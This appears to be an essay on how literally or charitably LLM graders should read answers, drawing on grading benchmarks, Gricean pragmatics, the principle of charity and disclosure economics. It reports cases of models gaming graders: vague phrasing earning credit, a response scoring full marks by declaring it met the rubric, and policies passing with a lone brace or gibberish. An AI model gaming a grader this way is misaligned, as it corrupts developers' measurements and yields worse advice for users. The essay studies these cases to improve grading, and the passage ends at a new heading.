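# How charitably an automated grader should read an answer

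## What an automated grader reads and how its reading can go wrong

An automated grader is a language model or program that reads an answer and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use graders to measure models, by running a model on a set of questions and counting how many answers pass. They also use them to train models, by turning each verdict into a number that training pushes the model to increase. Language models do the marking because human marking costs too much at this scale, and many useful questions, in medicine for instance, have no single right answer that a simple program could look up. Answers often hint at the required point or only half make it, so the grader needs a rule for how much unstated meaning to credit. This rule is its reading standard, whether or not it is written down.

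Suppose a patient asks about the side effects of a new tablet, and one of the grader's criteria is "tells the user to stop the drug and see a doctor if swelling appears". The answer says "watch for swelling and take appropriate steps".

A grader that reads literally credits only what the answer states. The answer mentions neither stopping the drug nor seeing a doctor, so the criterion is not met. A charitable grader resolves vagueness and omission in the answer's favour. It presumes the writer knew that the appropriate steps, when this drug causes swelling, are to stop taking it and see a doctor, so it marks the criterion as met. The ordinary-reader standard credits what a competent reader who had never seen the criterion would take the answer to mean. That reader learns that swelling is a bad sign and calls for some response, but not which response, so the criterion is not met. The charitable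 grader could fill the gap only because it had seen the criterion, which the patient has not.

Literal and ordinary reading agree here. Change the answer to "if your ankles swell, that's the end of these tablets for you, and you belong in a clinic the same day", and they part. The sentence contains no explicit instruction to stop and no doctor, so a sufficiently literal grader will refuse it, though almost any patient would understand it. (Linguists use the word implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it and the hearer works out from context.)

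Automated graders do read answers charitably in practice. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a new stent who asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the part of the world. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ across regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

### Two texts, both open to interpretation

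Besides the question and the answer, the grader receives something to compare the answer with. For questions with a known solution, this is a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave their graders the verified correct answers to 600 very hard exam questions and asked them to mark a model's answer to each as correct or incorrect. For open-ended questions, the comparison is usually a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) print their graders' full prompt, which asks for an explanation and a "met" or "not met" on every criterion.

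Much of that prompt is about how to read the rubric. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, so an answer that says "see a doctor if swelling appears" but never mentions stopping the drug fails a criterion that requires both. But if the criterion introduces its items with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not cover them all. The same answer would pass if the criterion were "recommends precautions such as stopping the drug and seeing a doctor". The prompt has no comparable rule for reading the answer, so the grader must decide how much it may infer from "appropriate steps".

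So the grader interprets two texts, and it can read one literally and the other charitably. Experts find this hard too. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the HealthBench set of health conversations and rubrics, two physicians per case judged the same response against the same criteria. Their agreement was 0.756 on balanced F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 1 when two raters always agree.

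In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 Thai bar exam essays using the same question, marking regulation and model answer. One candidate reached the right conclusion and reasoned about good faith, but never cited the section of the code that contains the good-faith exception. The examiners all saw the omission, but gave 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The regulation has no rule on whether the reasoning in a correct answer without its decisive citation is "unusable" or "good", so each examiner applied their own. The study also had 26 language models grade the same essays. On the three essays with this gap, 22 of the models scored in or near the generous examiners' range, and none consistently took the strict examiner's view.

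### How each reading invites exploitation

A grader that reads the rubric literally encourages answers that meet its wording but not its purpose. For example, an answer could meet a criterion requiring a warning about swelling by placing "stop the drug and see a doctor if swelling appears" fourteenth in a list of twenty bullet points, just below advice to double the dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes real faults of this sort, such as burying the decision under unrequested material or adding a needless high-risk test, which lose no points because no criterion names them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on questions where the honest response is that the evidence gives no answer. In one case, a response that asserted a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than the honest one.

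A better grader does not fix this, because the grader has applied the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong grader to train a model on medical questions. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

Reading the answer charitably has the opposite weakness, because it rewards vagueness. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had another model delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. As graders, GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits it had given the intact answers, and GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8%. When the model deleted the generic statements instead, the graders awarded 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore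 removed only about 11 percentage points more credit than deleting the generic statements. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *OPD Before RL*, in which a response received a full score for announcing a physics derivation and declaring that it met the rubric.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is credit the answer did not earn, and a false negative is a refusal of credit it did earn. If the ordinary-reader standard is right, the charitable grader's "met" for "take appropriate steps" is a false positive, and the literal grader's refusal of "that's the end of these tablets" is a false negative. If the charitable standard is right, the "met" verdict is correct. An error count therefore depends on the reading standard. Mahmoud and colleagues count errors against the majority vote of three leading models, and a panel that read answers differently would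 have produced different counts.

Studies also calculate error rates from different totals, so their figures are easy to misread. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the share of undeserving answers that get credit. Mahmoud and colleagues report errors as shares of all verdicts. They found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly refused credit for 6.8%, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% in science. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency, the share of a grader's errors that are false positives. The GPT-4o-mini figures above correspond to a leniency of about 60% in medicine and 82% in science.

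Graders with similar accuracy can differ widely in leniency. Across the 60 grader set-ups that Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared, accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. On the 124 items where nearly all set-ups agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false positive and every error by GPT-5.5 was a false negative. The exact split should be treated with some caution because the study took most of its ground truth from the graders' own consensus. Gupta and Joshi find a rough pattern in the literature, with exceptions on both sides, that programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example by not treating "0.5" and "1/2" as equal, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

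### Charity also excuses faults

In the swelling example, a charitable grader gives credit for a merit the answer only implies, but rubrics list faults too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions against 41,180 criteria, of which 12,218 described content to avoid. Suppose the tablet rubric takes points off an answer that "tells the user to keep taking the drug despite swelling", and the answer says "some swelling is normal and usually passes". A charitable grader assumes the writer meant trivial swelling and deducts nothing.

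A literal grader deducts nothing either, since the answer never tells anyone to keep taking anything. An instruction such as "count only what the answer explicitly states" therefore makes a grader strict about merits but lenient about faults. A grader using the ordinary-reader standard does deduct, because a patient who read that sentence would probably keep taking the tablets. It withheld credit earlier for the same reason.

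How much harm this does depends on the rubric. In the main collection that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria for content that should appear carried 90.2% of the weight, so a charitable grader would affect scores almost entirely by giving credit for that content. In HealthBench the share was 76.1%, which leaves more room for a charitable grader to excuse faults.

### What a reading standard is not

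The strict Thai examiner marked far lower than the other two only on the three essays with the missing-citation problem, averaging 1.33 against their 6.67 and 7.17. On the other 12 essays, the strict examiner averaged 5.50 and the others 6.25 and 6.08. Adding a constant to the strict examiner's marks would close the small gap on those 12 essays but leave most of the large gap on the other three. Three essays are a small sample, but the difference is hard to explain by general severity, a tendency to mark everything low.

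Partial credit concerns how much an incomplete answer is worth once the grader has decided what it says. A marker could give half the points for "see a doctor if swelling appears" without inferring anything, because the answer contains one of the two parts. If a grader gives half the points for "take appropriate steps", the score reflects its doubt about what the answer means. The Thai dispute mixes questions of meaning and worth. One examiner held that the good-faith rule was implicit in the essay, which is a claim about what the essay meant. The strict examiner treated the missing citation as decisive, which is largely a claim about how much the citation should count.

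Graders may also favour long or heavily formatted answers, which requires no inference about meaning. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that training raised a model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general chat requests, by 9.1 points, but by 2.5 points when the scoring controlled for style. Such a control would not help with "take appropriate steps", which is short and plain.

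### From verdicts to training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the grader's verdicts become rewards. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples several answers to one question (16 in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues) and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO also divides the difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of each adjustment but not its direction.

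In an invented group of eight answers, two bluntly tell the patient to stop the drug and see a doctor, and six say "take appropriate steps" in a soothing tone. The swelling criterion is worth 2 points. A criterion for reassuring language is worth 1 point, and only the six soothing answers earn it.

| Grader | Blunt, specific answers (2) | Soothing, vague answers (6) | Group average | Training reinforces |
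|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-reader | 2 points | 1 point | 1.25 | the specific answers |
| Charitable | 2 points | 3 points | 2.75 | the vague answers |

The specific answers earn 2 points in both rows, but the other answers' scores change, and under the charitable grader training pushes the model away from the advice that the criterion was meant to ensure. Fan and Yoon found the same reversal in recorded training groups, where removing one unearned credit could turn an answer from reinforced to discouraged. Without the second criterion, all eight answers would tie under the charitable grader, and the model would learn nothing from the question. A literal grader also does harm, because it marks down the patient-friendly phrasing about the clinic and the model drifts towards the rubric's wording.

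When a grader is used only for evaluation, its grades don't change the answers. If 3 in 100 answers say "take appropriate steps" and a charitable grader accepts them, it overstates the score on that criterion by 3 points, and by about the same amount each time the evaluation is repeated. In training, the answers change in response to the grades. The phrase fits any criterion that requires an action, and it becomes more common each time it earns an answer credit that a competing answer misses. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

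*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders for mathematics, reports that a grader that had done well on a fixed test passed bad answers during training. The policy learned to pass by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish. Accuracy fell, and the training run eventually collapsed.

It is unclear how well a fixed test can predict a grader's later failures. Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study they cite, a grader without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them, even though no model had been trained against the grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests more directly whether fixed tests predict what happens in training, using a task of explaining decisions made under coded rules. It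 measures several flawed graders on a controlled set of probes, then trains a small model against each while an exact checker scores every answer. On the probes, a grader that looked only at the final decision did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. In training, its rewards levelled off within a few steps, leaving the model little to learn from. The probes had revealed that flaw before training, whereas the mathematics grader's good test score did not reveal its problem with the opening brace.

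## What theories of communication say about unstated meaning

Philosophers and linguists have spent decades studying how much unstated meaning a hearer may infer, the same question a grader faces with "take appropriate steps". Most of them start from Paul Grice, the British philosopher who coined the word "implicature" and published the lecture "Logic and Conversation" in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?" This is literally a question about ability, which "yes" would answer, but in practice the hearer closes the door.

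### Grice's cooperative speaker

Grice held that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its shared purpose requires at that moment. He called this the cooperative principle and set out its maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant. Under Manner, they should be brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

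When a speaker seems to break a maxim, but the hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, the hearer looks for a belief that would make the remark cooperative. That belief is the implicature, provided the speaker could expect the hearer to find it.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, mention a well-known case, a letter of recommendation that praises the candidate's handwriting and never touches on the candidate's intellect. With a little detail added, the employer's reasoning goes like this:

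1. The employer wanted to know whether the candidate can do the job. The letter reports excellent handwriting.
2. That is far less information than the employer needs, so the letter seems to break the first Quantity maxim.
3. The writer taught the candidate for three years, so ignorance does not explain the gap.
4. The writer took the trouble to send a letter, so has not simply refused to help.
5. The letter makes sense if the writer thinks the candidate is weak and would rather not put that on paper.
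6. The writer could expect the employer to get this far and did nothing to prevent it. The letter therefore conveys that the candidate is weak.

The inference depends on all of these premises. If the writer had met the candidate only once, at a calligraphy class, step 3 would fail and the letter would imply nothing about the candidate's intellect.

The same procedure separates the two tablet answers. Suppose a patient asks what to do about swelling and reads "that's the end of these tablets for you, and you belong in a clinic the same day". The patient can easily work out that this means "stop taking them and get seen", because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant and no other instruction fits. A patient who reads "take appropriate steps" gets no further than step 2. The answer gives less than the patient needs, and the beliefs that might excuse this are that the patient already knows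 the steps or that the writer does not. Neither belief leads to "stop the drug and see a doctor".

Gricean reading can even count against an answer. Zaenen and colleagues' working assumption is that, without evidence to the contrary, a collaborative author "will say as much as she knows". When Sue says that she has four children, we conclude that she has no more than four. By the same reasoning, when a writer offers only "appropriate steps", a Gricean reader concludes that the writer had nothing more specific to offer, whereas a charitable grader would fill in the missing detail.

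Implicatures are also easy to withdraw. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that the speaker read it, but the speaker can add "but I decided to go play tennis instead" without contradiction. A grader that credits a criterion based on an implicature therefore has to read the whole answer, in case a later sentence withdraws the implicature.

Davies (2000) argues that linguists have relied on a misguided notion of cooperation, and that the idea running through Grice's work is rationality. On this view, the hearer need not think the speaker helpful, only that the speaker chose the words for some purpose the hearer can identify. Identifying that purpose is hard for a grader, because an answer addressed to a patient is also scored in training. "Take appropriate steps" is a puzzling thing to write if the purpose is to inform the patient. But the phrase is easy to write and sometimes gets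 credit, so the purpose of earning the point would explain it, and the grader need not assume that the writer knew more than the answer states.

### Charity and humanity

In philosophy, "charity" is a more specific rule than generosity. Neil L. Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 with an invented speaker, Charles, who makes five assertions about someone named Caesar: that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and married Boadicea. To identify whom Charles means, Wilson picks the person who makes the most of these assertions true. Julius Caesar fits the first four, while Boadicea's real husband, a British king who lived a century later, fits only the fifth. Charles therefore means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

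W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson extended the principle from names to whole languages. In Davidson's version, we understand others best when we interpret them "in a way that optimises agreement". He is addressing the problem of interpreting an unknown language when the only evidence is the sentences people utter and the circumstances in which they utter them. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson starts by assuming that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true, and then works out the meanings.

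A grader has the opposite problem, because it can interpret the words, at least in outline, but has to find out whether the writer is right. If it starts by presuming that the writer is mostly right, it assumes what the exam was meant to test. Davidson's "agreement" also means agreement with the interpreter, which makes the problem worse because a grader has a rubric or reference answer. To optimise agreement, it would choose whichever meaning brings the answer closest to the key, for example by reading "appropriate steps" as "stop the drug and see a doctor".

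Wilson's example is milder than this. Charles makes five claims, and the four true ones show what he is talking about, so the fifth can be recognized as a mistake. Similarly, if a long answer discusses the tablet correctly for three paragraphs and then calls it "the ointment", a grader can safely conclude that "the ointment" means the tablet. The grader can be charitable about what a word refers to and still be strict about what the writer claims. Charitable reading becomes circular when the doubtful phrase is the only evidence of whether the answer meets the criterion.

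Philosophers have since distinguished at least four presumptions under the same name, which are that the speaker uses words in the ordinary way, makes true statements, makes valid arguments, or says something interesting. Some are safer than others in an exam. Presuming ordinary usage does no harm, and the literal grader that refused the sentence about the clinic should have presumed it. Presuming that statements are true is circular, for the reason just given. Presuming that arguments are valid has the same fault in mathematics, where the grader would fill in a missing step of a proof when the marks were for finding that step.

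The assumption that a speaker has something to say appears at least as early as the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE. It considers a person who vows to donate "the value of my leg", although a leg has no legal valuation apart from the body. Rabbi Meir held that nobody makes a statement for nothing, so the vow must have a meaning and some sum must be due. This assumption is sensible for vows, because a person who makes one presumably wants to give something, but much less sensible for graded answers, because a writer with nothing to say still has an obvious reason to write something, which is to earn points.

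Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973 as an alternative to the principle of charity. Under his principle, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs and desires connect with each other and with the world in some intelligible way. Daniel Dennett's formula is to attribute "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". An interpreter applying charity prefers the reading on which the speaker is right, whereas one applying humanity can read the speaker as wrong, as long as a person in that position could easily make that mistake.

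Suppose a third answer about the tablets says, "If your ankles swell, put your feet up for a few days." A grader following charity would look for a way to make this true, and could suppose the writer meant the harmless swelling that follows a day of standing. A grader following humanity would ask who would write such a sentence. It would probably be someone who knows that tired ankles swell but not that this drug makes swelling a warning sign. That is an ordinary mistake, so the grader attributes it to the writer and marks the criterion "not met". Under the same principle, the grader would not penalize clumsy wording such as "If your feet blow up, bin the pills and get seen", which could hardly come from someone who did not know what to do.

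The principle of humanity is the better grading rule of the two, but it often doesn't settle the grade. "Take appropriate steps" could come from a writer who knew the steps and was being brief, or from one who didn't know them and was hiding it. Both are easy to imagine, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. Imagining oneself in the writer's position is also less reliable when the writer is a language model. A person who can explain how a drug works has usually heard of its main danger, but it is less clear that a model that can explain the drug also knows the danger.

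### The dispute over what a text implies

In 2005, computational linguists faced nearly the same problem as today's automated graders. A research competition called PASCAL asked programs to judge whether the second of two short texts followed from the first. If the first text is an answer and the second is a criterion, the task is rubric grading. The organisers called the relation "textual entailment", but they accepted many pairs in which the second text did not logically follow from the first, and Zaenen and colleagues asked for a clearer boundary on what counted.

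Zaenen and colleagues base their proposal on what an author is responsible for. An author who writes that Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night is committed to Hall's having been in Baghdad that night, because the meaning of the words alone entails it. Some words and constructions also commit the author to something even when the sentence is negated. "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both commit the author to Bush's being right. This is usually called presupposition, though Zaenen and colleagues prefer "conventional implicature". They also hold the author responsible for implicatures that a word carries in most contexts, such as "not all" for "some", unless the sentence itself cancels them.

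They exclude implicatures that depend on a particular situation, like the one in the handwriting letter, because an isolated sentence gives too little context to work them out. They admit world knowledge only if it is common and static, such as the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq. This standard is broader than strict entailment, but it still excludes several of PASCAL's official answers.

One such pair moved from "Hippos do come into conflict with people quite often" to "Hippopotamus attacks human", which the organisers had marked true. Someone who knows hippos well might assume that every conflict is an attack, but that isn't in the sentence. Another pair went from green cards "becoming more difficult to obtain" to their being difficult to obtain now, although a thing can become more difficult and still be easy. In a third, a statement attributed to al Qaida claimed a kidnapping, and the organisers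 accepted that the kidnapping had happened. In each case the reader has to add something, and in the al Qaida example the reader has to trust a source that the author had pointedly avoided endorsing.

In *Robust Textual Inference*, the abstract of a Stanford talk, Manning (2006) set a different goal, which was for a system to draw conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. Manning wanted programs that could match meanings better than keyword search does. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether an inference comes from the language or from knowledge of the world, as long as people make it. By that standard, if most readers would take the hippo sentence to be about attacks, "true" is the right label.

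For a grader, Manning's goal is close to the ordinary-reader standard, and the standard of Zaenen and colleagues is closer to literal reading. The hippo pair suggests that the human standard is harder to apply than it looks, because anyone who judges such a pair has read both sentences. A person who read only the first might picture trampled crops or an overturned canoe, but someone who has also read "attacks human" can easily take "conflict" to mean "attack". A grader with a rubric in its prompt has the same problem, because it has read the rubric and is asked what a person who hasn't read it would infer.

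Zaenen and colleagues traced some of the odd labels to how the pairs were collected. The organisers seem to have taken snippets about the same event from different news sources, so the two sentences often fitted the same facts without either implying the other. One outlet wrote that the White House had failed to act on a threat, and another that it had ignored the threat. The sentences share only the claim that the White House did not act. The first does not imply the second, because a government can discuss a threat for months and then fail to act. An answer and a rubric also concern the same question, so similar near misses should be common in grading, and a shared topic is poor evidence that the answer makes the rubric's point.

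The paper also contains a warning for literal graders, because giving credit for matching words differs from giving credit for what the words state. "All companies have to file annual reports" entails that all Fortune 500 companies do, though it never mentions them, but it does not entail that all companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Negation reverses the direction of entailment between specific and general terms. "Bill didn't kill John" entails that Bill did not murder John, while "Bill didn't murder John" does not rule out that Bill killed him. In a medical rubric, "avoid all anti-inflammatory painkillers" covers ibuprofen without naming it, but "avoid ibuprofen" does not cover the whole class. A grader that looks for matching words could easily get both painkiller cases wrong.

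### Writers who gain from being believed

Zaenen and colleagues explicitly assume that the author is trustworthy. In the early 1980s, economists studied the opposite case, in which a seller knows the quality of the goods, earns more if the buyer thinks it is high, and will never deal with that buyer again. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked how much such a seller would reveal who could stay silent or be vague but could not lie.

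Grossman's example is a box that can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The buyer cannot see inside but knows that the seller knows how many apples it holds. A label reading "at least six apples" would be true of a box of sixty, but a seller with sixty apples, or even seven, would have written the higher number and charged more. The buyer therefore concludes that the box contains exactly six, and by the same reasoning that a box with no label is empty. In general, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and a seller who foresees this discloses everything.

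Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report or conceal each piece but may not misreport it, and a report can be exact or so vague that it rules nothing out. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer's best strategy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

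A small numerical example shows why readers cannot keep giving silence a middling value. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each writer either proves their quality or stays silent. The reader values the work at the quality they expect it to have. A reader who knows nothing else might value silence at the average, 2.

| Reader's value for silence | Who gains by speaking | Who is still silent | True average of the silent |
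|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 0, 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | nobody | 0 | 0 |

The rows are steps in a reader's reasoning, and no time has to pass between them. At each step, the reader sees that the best of the silent writers has a reason to speak up, and so thinks less of those who stay silent. This continues until only the worst writer has nothing to gain by speaking.

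A reader who stays on the first row resembles a charitable grader. Writers of quality 0, 1 and 2 stay silent and receive 2 each, so the average amount received across all five qualities is 2.6, although the true average quality is 2. The bigger problem is that writers have no incentive to improve from 0 to 2, because they already receive 2 by staying silent.

Applied to answers, extreme scepticism treats "take appropriate steps" like a label that promises at least zero apples. The phrase is consistent with knowing what to do and with not knowing, and a writer who knew could have said it in a few more words. The sceptical reader refuses credit. A literal reader refuses it too, but the two disagree about the sentence on the clinic. It withholds nothing, so the sceptic has no complaint, however informal the wording. Scepticism in this sense concerns missing content, and literalism concerns form.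 (Some legal rules take a similar line and read unclear text against the party who wrote it.)

### Where the disclosure result breaks down

Grossman's argument covers only statements that anyone can check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box. It does not cover "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody could say what would settle the claim. Buyers should treat such a statement as if the seller had said nothing. Graded answers contain both kinds of statement. A grader can check a dose or an instruction against the rubric, but it can't check an answer's praise of itself. The response that got a full score in physics by declaring that it met the rubric was making the second kind of statement. A sceptical grader would have ignored the declaration and scored the derivation.

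Disclosure must also have no drawbacks. Grossman admits that a doctor could hardly explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient without first passing on years of medical training. In an answer, disclosure adds length, which takes up the reader's time and makes the important sentence harder to find. Suppose that in the numerical case proving one's quality takes 1.25 off the writer's payoff, and let the reader again begin by valuing silence at 2. The writer of quality 4 speaks and keeps 2.75. The writer of quality 3 would keep only 1.75 and stays silent at first, but once the writer of quality 4 has spoken, the silent writers average 1.5, so the writer of quality 3 does better by speaking too. The writers still silent have qualities 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. The writer of quality 2 would keep 0.75 by speaking, which is less than 1, so the process stops there.

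Silence is now worth 1, and a reader who values it at 0 underrates two of the three silent writers. When saying more takes effort, some omissions are innocent, and extreme scepticism produces false negatives. It also pushes writers to mention everything, contrary to Grice's second maxim of Quantity, and this leads to the answer with twenty bullet points.

The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. If half the sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, they stay silent, and their goods average 2. Sellers who know that they have 2, 3 or 4 still speak, but those who know that they have 0 or 1 stay silent because buyers can't tell them from the sellers who don't know. The average quality among all silent sellers is then about 1.57, so a buyer who assumed the worst would be badly wrong.

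This failure applies only partly to grading. A seller who has never counted the apples may still have a full box, but a writer who does not know what to do about swelling has no unstated instruction for the patient to receive. If the criterion concerns what the patient reads, the grader is right to refuse credit whether the writer was ignorant or merely brief.

Ignorance of the rubric matters more in grading. Sellers know that buyers pay for apples, but a writer may not know what the grader is looking for. A writer may know that swelling calls for a doctor and leave it out because the question seemed to be about dosage. The grader, with the criterion in front of it, sees an omission. It cannot safely infer from this that the writer does not know, so a developer who wants to measure a model's knowledge should be wary of sceptical grading. A sceptical grader makes a worse mistake on questions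 where the evidence gives no answer. It treats an honest "the studies do not settle this" as withholding and penalises the best response available.

The result also needs readers who follow the reasoning to the last row of the table, and many people do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders held private information and chose whether to share it with receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and the expectations they reported were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

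In the 0-to-4 case, a reader of this sort might assume that silent writers have an average quality of 1.2. Writers of quality 0 and 1 would then stay silent, and since their true average is 0.5, the reader would overestimate them by 0.7 on average. This is a problem for the ordinary-reader standard, which has so far looked like the safe middle course. Ordinary readers may be too trusting about what an answer leaves out, and a grader that imitates them well will make the same mistake. To correct it, the grader would need feedback on whether the writer knew the missing point, which it doesn't normally get.

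### Whether language models draw the same inferences

These theories describe what a reader should infer, or what people do infer. A language model asked to read like a person might do neither. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with 271 short texts, each containing an implicature and a follow-up remark that cancels it. In one, a speaker asks "Do you need help with anything?" and is told that a third person was looking for someone to do a job, which implies that the speaker could help that person. The follow-up, "Though they must be done by now," cancels that implication.

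People rated how likely the implied claim was, with or without the follow-up, and models judged it true or false. The scores below are for the conversations in the set, some from earlier test collections and some from recorded telephone calls. To pass the revision task, a reader had to recognise the implied claim and then become less confident in it after the follow-up cancelled it.

| Task | People | Best model |
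|---|---|---|
| Recognise the implicature, test dialogues | 0.91 | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Recognise the implicature, telephone calls | 0.78 | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Recognise and then revise, test dialogues | 0.90 | 0.76 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |
| Recognise and then revise, telephone calls | 0.72 | 0.40 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

On the telephone calls, every model but Llama 3.3 70B recognised implicatures less often than it would have by guessing. There were only 50 such items, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.60 is nine items. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

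On the step from "some" to "not all", the best models matched the human score of 1.0. But in a control test, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the utterance and asked only about the implied claim. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored 1.0 on this test, so they already accepted the claim without the utterance. A grader that did the same would mark a criterion as met because it is plausible, whatever the answer contains. This could be one reason some graders kept awarding most of their credits after Fan and Yoon had the required content deleted.

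The revision scores matter for answers that take back what they said, such as one that tells the patient to stop the tablets and then adds that most people find they can carry on taking them. On the telephone calls, GPT-5.4's confidence stayed steady after an irrelevant remark in 96% of cases, but the model scored only 32% when the follow-up should have lowered its confidence and 32% when it should have raised it. The second 32% is probably too low, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated the model's confidence from ten sampled replies, and if all ten already agreed, the estimate could not rise.

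A grader's reading also depends on how much it reasons before answering. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the amount of reasoning. A typical item gives the sentence "Some boys play" and asks whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Either answer is logically consistent with the sentence, so the experiment measures which reading a model chooses rather than its accuracy.

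In 30 of 40 open models, more thinking made the reading of "some" or "or" more literal. The share of answers that read "some" as "not all" fell by 51.3 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, and by 20.6 points for GPT-5 between its lowest and highest effort settings. Kou and colleagues also cut off the models' reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer. The models tended to endorse the everyday reading early on, then dropped it. In Qwen3-8B, a reasoning budget of 128 tokens raised the share of "not all" readings by 37.2 points, while a budget of 1,024 tokens lowered it by 21.8.

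The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally with thinking switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in one answer format but read it slightly more literally in another. Thinking also does not make models read everything literally. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on indirect answers in one collection and 10.7 on figurative language, where the hearer has to use the context. More thinking might therefore help a grader understand the sentence about the clinic but also lead it to reject "some patients get swelling" when a criterion asks the answer to make clear that not all patients do. A developer who raises a grader's reasoning effort to make it more accurate may also change how literally it reads answers, even if the prompt stays the same.

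Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that some models are similarly literal about conditionals. They compared 25 models with an equal number of people in each of four languages. In every language, people added pragmatic inferences to the logic of "if", while some models followed the logic perfectly and ignored those inferences. A patient who reads "stop if your ankles swell" will probably also understand "otherwise carry on", and a grader that read as literally as those models would miss that.

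Models can also infer too much. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave twelve models a question and the situation in which someone asks it, and had them choose among five things the speaker might be implying. On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.67, while people scored 0.88. Arai and Ren picked these items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, so the gap is larger than it would be on everyday cases. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

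Arai and Ren call this over-commitment, where the model picks a reading that the situation permits but does not support. They tried prompts that discouraged it, including one that asked for a charitable interpretation and another that walked the model through the question, the context and the speaker's likely intent. On the full set of items, these prompts raised GPT-5-nano's score from 41% to as much as 73%, while the larger models' scores hardly changed. The charitable prompt concerned the speaker's motives, telling models not to attribute hostility without evidence. No item required the models to presume that the speaker had the facts right.

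## How courts and patent offices read unclear statements

Courts and patent offices interpret unclear texts whose authors usually gain from one reading, and unlike most graders, they publish their reasons. American law has at least five rules that bear on grading. Only some favour the author, and the reasons behind the rules are more useful to a grader's designer than the outcomes.

### A true answer that misled

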